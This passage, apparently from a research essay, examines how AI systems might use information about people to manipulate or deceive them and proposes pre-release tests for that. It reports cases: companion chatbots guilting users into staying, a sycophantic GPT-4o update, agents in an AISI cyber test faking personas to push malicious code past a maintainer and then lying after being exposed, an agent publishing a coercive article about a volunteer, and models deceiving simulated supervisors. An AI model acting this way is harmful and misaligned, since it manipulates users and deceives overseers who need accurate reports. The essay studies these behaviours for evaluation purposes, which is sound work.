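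The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce such failures, so 11 in 20 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also generated text suggesting that the situation might be a test, and this may have changed its behavior.

The abilities involved in deceiving a person across several meetings have appeared separately, in different experiments. Models treat some named people differently, memory systems keep records about users, and models carrying out a long series of tasks make false statements along the way. None of these experiments shows one system combining these abilities to keep one person believing something false as that person learns more.

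A version of LH-Deception with two supervisors could test whether the performer tracks what each supervisor knows. Suppose the performer gives Ruth and Naomi the same false sales figure in separate runs, and only Ruth later mentions that she has read the original file. A performer that tracks what its supervisor knows should stop using the false figure with Ruth, or change its explanation, and carry on as before with Naomi. If a newcomer who has not read the file then replaces Ruth, this performer might return to the original lie. A performer that had only learned to avoid the figure would avoid it with the newcomer too.

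This would need more runs than the original experiment. With 20 runs for each supervisor, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 18% in the use of the false figure, but they could easily miss a smaller drop.

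## Cases from deployed systems and live tests

The supervisors in those simulations were language models, so nobody was harmed when a performer misled them. Incidents outside the laboratory involve people who can lose money, reputations or software. These incidents can show that a harm can occur without a criterion, but they are much weaker evidence that a criterion made the harm worse, because usually nobody knows how the same system would have treated someone else.

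### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending an ordinary farewell, such as saying it was time to head out. The researchers collected 200 replies from each chatbot app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, or hinted at something the user would miss.

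The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced no manipulative replies. The researchers' reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The researchers opened a new account or started a fresh conversation each time so that the app would have no memory of earlier chats. The apps therefore had no long-standing model of the user to base these tactics on, and the manipulation did not require specificity or persistence across sessions. The replies depended on one fact about the user, that she was leaving, but this is true of everyone who says goodbye.

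Treatment still varied between users. Even PolyBuzz let people go without pressure about four times in ten. The difference could come from chance, from the character the chatbot was playing (on three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random), or from something in the four earlier messages. The audit cannot separate these explanations because the researchers coded the tactic in each reply, but not whether the reply drew on what the user had said.

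An experiment by the same researchers shows that a fixed message is enough. They had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied with one of six prepared messages, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Participants who stayed earned a small bonus, which the researchers had not mentioned beforehand.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds, on average | Extra messages, on average |
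|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.46 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

Some of the extra messages were sent out of politeness. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, those who saw the hint were more curious than those who saw an ordinary goodbye but expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment does not seem to explain why people stayed.

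The second experiment also varied the length of the conversation before the farewell. The hint worked about as well after five minutes as after fifteen, which is evidence that the tactic does not depend on first building a relationship, at least over that span. The result provides little evidence about the value of a user model, because a message prepared in advance cannot use anything the chatbot learned in the extra ten minutes.

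None of these studies tested an account with a long history. If Ruth had talked to a companion every night for a year, the app might have stored the fact that she finds it hard to leave anyone who sounds hurt. It could then use the plea on her and the hint on somebody else. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen tactics based on guilt. Tests on new accounts cannot reveal whether an app tailors its tactics to the user, but an auditor could find out by saying goodbye from accounts with different histories.

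### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

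Williams and colleagues simulated this same incentive, but here the ratings came from real users. The outcome was similar, although OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also did not report whether ChatGPT treated unusually dependent or gullible users differently, so we cannot tell whether it learned to single them out.

The sycophancy did not require specificity. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes a single default personality for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A chatbot that tends to agree with users can tell Ruth that her angry letter is justified after reading only the letter. Its reply depends on her opinion, which is a minimal form of causal use, but does not require any information from her earlier conversations.

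OpenAI wrote that user memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy "in some cases", but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no figures and described no test. Jain and colleagues later found in experiments that the effect of a memory profile varied between models, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement but does not confirm it.

The statement is hard to interpret for another reason. The update included changes meant to make better use of memory, and those changes reached everyone. The facts stored in Ruth's account are a separate possible cause. To estimate how far the update made stored facts more harmful, OpenAI could have switched memory off for a random group of users and calculated

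*D* = (*A*ₒₙ − *A*ₒff after the update) − (*A*ₒₙ − *A*ₒff before it)

where *A* is the share of answers that agree uncritically, with memory on or off. Suppose the shares were 22% and 20% before the update and 40% and 35% after it. *D* would be 3 points, while agreement without any memory would have risen by 15. Memory would then be an aggravating factor in a problem that mostly did not depend on it.

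OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in trials that measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the users seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's checks before release tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

### False identities and a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

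AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so these were not the systems the public uses. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, adds that faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, since AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with the correct instructions.

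In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The agent was trying to deceive an overseer, since the maintainer decides which changes to accept.

The agent had researched the maintainers, but public accounts give few details of what it found. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent picked out two developers through coincidental matches and wrongly took them to be part of the exercise. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

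The Danish signature looks like causal use, though nobody saw what the agent would have written to a maintainer who spoke only English. The signature is not evidence of specificity, because millions of people speak Danish. The main tactic, making it look as if independent reviewers approved of the code, needed no personal information.

The agent adapted after Sinan Can Demir, a student with no part in the test, posted a public warning about the code. The Record reports that the agent then removed evidence and claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident. It also timed further false endorsements so that they would look independent.

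This case resembles the lie about Monday's typing error more closely than anything in the simulations does, because the overseer could learn the truth from someone else and the agent changed its story when the truth came out. But the warning was on a public page, so the agent could have responded to it without tracking what the maintainer in particular believed. AISI links the changes to the public challenge, not to any reply from the maintainer. Reuters could not reach the project's creator, so the creator's side of the exchange is missing.

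Demir's experience is better documented. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that the agent's counterarguments had made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions, and held firm. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that he had also assumed he was arguing with a human. The deception relied on confident technical explanations and a second account that agreed with the first. Both would probably have had some effect on any stranger who raised the alarm.

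The agent had to keep its own story consistent within the run. AISI also found that one agent had left accounts and instructions online, which later agents discovered and reused. That record persisted across runs, but it described tools and accounts rather than a person.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation of the real incident. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether attacking would do harm. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall.

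That is a behavioural test of causal use, and the result was negative, because a fact about the target that should have stopped the attack made no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The small models that leaked secrets even though they could tell proper from improper sharing had a similar gap between what they represented and what they did.

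The edits changed whether the target was real but kept the target's identity the same. Researchers could adapt the two-supervisor test to this case by letting only one of two matched maintainers read the student's warning.

### An attack on a named volunteer

Another agent focused its attack on a volunteer's identity. In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands each change. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he says the agent then published an article disparaging his character to shame him into accepting the code. Anthropic similarly describes the incident as an attempt to coerce him.

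The article used information about one named person. The agent did not need to re-identify him, because he had handled its request in public. It also did not need a long memory of him, only the rejection and whatever it could find out. The rejection may have been the only trigger. If so, the agent would have written an article about any maintainer who rejected its request, with different details. The case cannot show whether this is true, because there was no second maintainer to compare him with.

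This is a privacy case only in a loose sense. Few volunteer code reviewers expect an AI agent to publish an essay about their character, but such an attack can rely entirely on public facts, and the agent was not repeating a user's secret. The case therefore cannot show what a leak from an assistant's memory requires, and the experiments on memory services are better evidence for that.

It is also unclear how much of this the agent did on its own initiative. The maintainer it attacked could see the article but not the agent's instructions, and did not at first know who ran the agent. The operator came forward only later.

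### Which cases come to light

Most of these cases became public because somebody noticed something odd, and people notice some kinds of manipulation more easily than others. Suppose 100 systems use the same crude tactic on everyone and another 100 tailor their tactics to each user. If people detect 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public hears of 20 systems from the first group and two from the second. Tailoring would then seem ten times rarer than the crude tactic, even though the two are equally common.

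The companion-app research is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the six kinds of farewell reply and said what they would do next. The hint about one more thing made people no more inclined to quit the app or warn others than a neutral reply did, so the tactic that had held people longest was among the least likely to cause complaints. A fault that affects everyone is also easier to spot, because users can compare their chats. If a chatbot mentioned her sister at a bad moment, Ruth would have nobody else's chat to compare it with.

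Internal evidence could fill this gap, but outsiders rarely have it for commercial apps, and it is not always conclusive. In its August report, AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, even though AISI had transcripts of the agent's reasoning.

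## What evaluators test now and what they could test first

An AI company could collect much of the evidence missing from these incidents before it releases a product. Current rules and company policies cover manipulation, but they concentrate on whether a model can change people's beliefs or behaviour rather than on whether it uses information about a person to do so.

### European rules

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, either by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the distortion was nobody's objective.

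Ruth's debt might count as an economic situation, though a court could require something more severe. Her habit of agreeing to things after a night shift is harder to fit into the list. The listed vulnerabilities are all group traits, so a system with only a group profile could break the law. Article 5 does not prescribe a test for any of the four criteria, but to prove that a system exploited Ruth's debt, an investigator would probably need evidence that the debt affected what the system wrote or whom it contacted.

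The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with other parts of the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They commit to assessing four risks, including harmful manipulation through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition covers only the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", so it would include a tactic used on a million nurses but not the same tactic used on Ruth alone. Deception of overseers comes under loss of control, another of the four risks. Privacy is only an example of what developers should consider when they look for further risks.

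Personalised targeting implies causal use, but the code does not require a test that isolates it. A developer could give a chatbot people's profiles and find it persuasive, but never test it without the profiles. The code's general standards would support a better test. Developers have to match the conditions in which they expect people to use a model, including the surrounding software, so if a product will have memory, they should test the model with memory switched on. The code also suggests varying individual parts of an evaluation, which could include the user's data.

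### Company policies

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial that measured participants' attitudes before and after they encountered a chatbot with explicit steering, one with non-explicit steering or a baseline without AI. The groups did not differ in the information the chatbot had about them, so the trial measured harmful outcomes but none of the four criteria.

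Google has a separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to find and use relevant details of its setting. Those details could include an overseer's identity, but the threshold does not require testing the model with different overseers.

OpenAI's policy has changed more. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who said it was a mistake to downgrade deception, and a safety researcher who found the change reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to evaluate before release.

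OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU code, again lists harmful manipulation as a risk. But it sets no risk levels for manipulation and puts monitoring after release ahead of testing beforehand, so it includes no test of any of the four criteria. It does set levels for loss of control, and a model at the second level can reliably evade detection across several kinds of evaluation. That level describes hiding from overseers in general and doesn't require the model to tailor a lie to a particular overseer.

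Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. It recommends, among other things, that the industry provide evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, its list of risks did not include manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic said the framework covered manipulation.

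Companies also publish system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test that *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises. In the test, a version of the model with reduced safety training tried to run influence campaigns, including one to suppress voting, on a simulated social network with moderators and opponents. The test covers personalised targeting as well as persuasion and deception. But a campaign could succeed by sending everyone the same message, so a high score would not be evidence of causal use.

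### Four measures for ranking a test

An evaluator with limited time must decide which criterion to test first, or whether to skip them and look for harm directly. The choice depends partly on how many harms a negative result would rule out. That number depends on which harms need the criterion and how many kinds of request the test covers. Even if 300 randomly chosen requests show no sign of causal use, up to 1% of similar requests could still involve it, possibly including the requests about loans. This limit holds at 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

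The amount of data a test needs also varies widely. Suppose a chatbot presses Ruth to take a loan in 20% of its replies when it lacks her data and 30% when it has it. An evaluator would need about 290 replies per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an average shift of 0.6 points in people's beliefs would take about 21,000 people per group, by the earlier estimate.

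Tests also differ in the access they require. Some need only a system's outputs. Others need logs, such as memory files and records of what the software put into the context. Others need the weights, which let an evaluator read and alter activations. The EU code gives evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate, but outside auditors rarely get it.

The last measure is how far evaluators can trust the existing tests. Comparing replies is fairly reliable. Tests of a model's internals are less reliable because a probe that does well on artificial prompts can do poorly on natural conversations. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which affects every row of the table.

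| What to test | Harms a negative result would count against | Cost | Access | Trust in existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal use | Targeted manipulation, lies fitted to one person, threats based on a private fact, leaks through an agent's choices, long deception | Low | Outputs, and control over the user data | Good for the requests tested |
| Specificity | Re-identification, threats based on a private fact, long deception | Medium, because matched controls take work to find | Outputs and realistic personal data | Moderate; few tests use matched controls |
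| Persistence | Long deception, unless the overseer supplies the record | Very low | Outputs, with logs to confirm | Good for storage, weaker for whether the system reads the record |
| Updating | Long deception of an overseer who can learn the truth elsewhere | Low | Outputs, with logs to find the cause of a failure | Moderate, because the right inference can be debatable |
| Harmful outcomes | Only the harm measured, but whatever its cause | High | People, or data on real use | Good for averages, poor for small groups |

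### Arguments for each order

Causal use seems the natural feature to test first, because a user model that doesn't affect what the system does cannot help it choose a lie, a threat or the right moment to sell. A negative result would therefore count against more harms than one for any other feature in the table. But a test can miss the situations in which the system does use its user model, as standard benchmarks often missed the chatbots that had learned to encourage gullible users. A negative result can also go out of date. If the company replaces the model that reads Ruth's memory file, the new model may use facts that the old one ignored.

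Group profiles can do serious damage that a test for specificity would miss. An evaluator who found no specificity and stopped there would have approved the chatbots that singled out gullible users. The argument for testing specificity first is that causal use is common and mostly harmless. Nearly any assistant will suggest cheaper hotels to a user who mentions a debt. A system that acts on details particular to Ruth is more worrying, and only a comparison with a matched control can detect this.

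The reason to test persistence first is mainly that it takes little effort. The company decides whether its product has a memory, and an auditor can check this quickly. When a harm requires several criteria, a negative result on any of them ends the investigation, so it saves work to start with the test that takes the least effort relative to its chance of a negative result.

In a hypothetical example, a persistence test costs $100 and has a 50% chance of a negative result, while a causal-use test costs $2,000 and has a 20% chance. If the results are independent and testing stops after a negative result, starting with persistence costs $100 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,100 on average, and starting with causal use costs $2,000 + 0.8 × $100 = $2,080.

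That calculation applies only to harms that need persistence, and most harms don't. The companion apps pressured users to stay even when their accounts or conversations were new. A system without a memory feature may also have a record that is missing from its design documents, such as a log that an agent rereads.

An evaluator could also ignore user models and measure harm directly. Harm is what people care about, and this is the only approach that would detect manipulation that uses the same message on everyone. OpenAI already prefers something close to this. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting on 17 July the EU's AI Office discussed using information about real-world use to complement pre-release tests.

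Monitoring after release, however, detects harm only after somebody has suffered it, and it may miss deception because an overseer who believes a lie will not report it. It also gives little guidance on what to fix. If users of an assistant start taking out more bad loans, the company will not know whether to delete the assistant's memory files about them or retrain the model.

None of these orders is best for every system, because a product's design can already settle some of the questions.

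### Three systems, three first tests

A chatbot without memory starts each conversation with no information about Ruth, so a long test of persistence would be wasted. The evaluator should begin with causal use inside one conversation. In half of the test conversations, Ruth mentions that she tends to agree to things after a night shift. In the other half, she makes a neutral remark of the same length. Every conversation ends with the same question about a loan, and the evaluator compares how often the chatbot urges her to sign that night. This test requires only the chatbot's outputs. Many people share the weakness Ruth mentions, but knowing about it is enough for targeted manipulation.

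For an assistant with memory, evaluators should first test what it stores and which person it links the information to. The evaluator mentions the debt once on Ruth's account and, a few days later, reads the memory file or asks a related question from her account and from someone else's. This test takes little effort and should come before a causal-use test, because a memory file can expose Ruth even if the assistant never uses it, and a causal-use test would miss that risk.

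A coding agent that sees its user's e-mail address may know something about that user before the first message. If the user is well known, the address can bring up what the model learned about them in training, as it did in the experiment with named AI researchers. Evaluators should therefore test specificity first. An evaluator could give the agent the same finished task under the address of a well-known researcher who checks its work, under the address of an obscure colleague with the same employer and job, and with no address. Each time, the agent reports which of its own tests failed, and the evaluator compares the report with the real results. Such a report has a correct answer, unlike an opinion or an estimate, so the evaluator can tell which version is false.

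Testing only ordinary users would miss this. The developer may also be able to avoid the problem by not giving the agent the address, but the evaluator would still have to check folder names and memory files, which can also identify the user.

### A minimal test set

One small set of tests can cover all four criteria. The evaluator sends the same request with the real person's data, with a matched control's data and with no data, then repeats all three after a delay and again after a correction, for a total of nine conditions. The personal data should come from people who have agreed to the test. They don't need to see the replies, some of which could be manipulative.

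In the delayed conditions, the evaluator supplies the data in one session and makes the request in a later one without repeating the data. In the corrected conditions, the evaluator also supplies new information between the two sessions, such as the news that Ruth has paid off her debt. The wait between sessions has to be the same in both sets of conditions.

| Comparison | Criterion it isolates |
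|---|---|
| Ruth's data and no data, in the same session | Causal use |
| Ruth's data and the matched control's data, in the same session | Specificity |
| Ruth's data and no data, after a delay | Persistence |
| Ruth's data with and without a correction, after the same delay | Updating |

The evaluator has to decide in advance what to count, for example the share of replies that press Ruth to take a loan. If half of the replies generated without any data about her also do this, the chatbot is pressing everyone, and the problem does not depend on a user model.

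A count like this can miss differences in what the chatbot says to each person. The chatbot might push the loan equally often with Ruth's data and with Naomi's, but mention Ruth's sister in one case and Naomi's broken car in the other. The evaluator can also show pairs of replies to a judge who knows both women's histories and ask which reply in each pair was written with Ruth's data. A judge who is guessing will be right about half the time. With about 200 pairs, the evaluator has an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

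For updating, it helps to add a tenth condition in which the system has the correct information from the start. Let *H*ₒₗd be the share of harmful replies when the system has only the old fact, *H*ₙₑw the share when it has only the new one, and *H*c the share after a correction. Then

*U* = (*H*ₒₗd − *H*c) / (*H*ₒₗd − *H*ₙₑw)

is 1 if the correction works completely and 0 if it has no effect. Suppose the chatbot presses the loan in 60% of replies when it knows about the debt, in 20% when it has only ever known Ruth as debt-free, and in 50% after she reports paying the debt off. *U* is then 10/40, or 0.25, so the old fact still has most of its influence.

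If Ruth's data made no difference to the replies within a single session, the later comparisons can't show whether the system kept or revised the data, and the evaluator has to check the logs. After the delay, someone should also send the request from Naomi's account, as in the test of the assistant with memory.

The ten conditions need 290 replies each, or 2,900 in total. The evaluator should spread them over many volunteers and many kinds of request, because 290 answers to one question from Ruth would reveal little about how the system treats anyone else.
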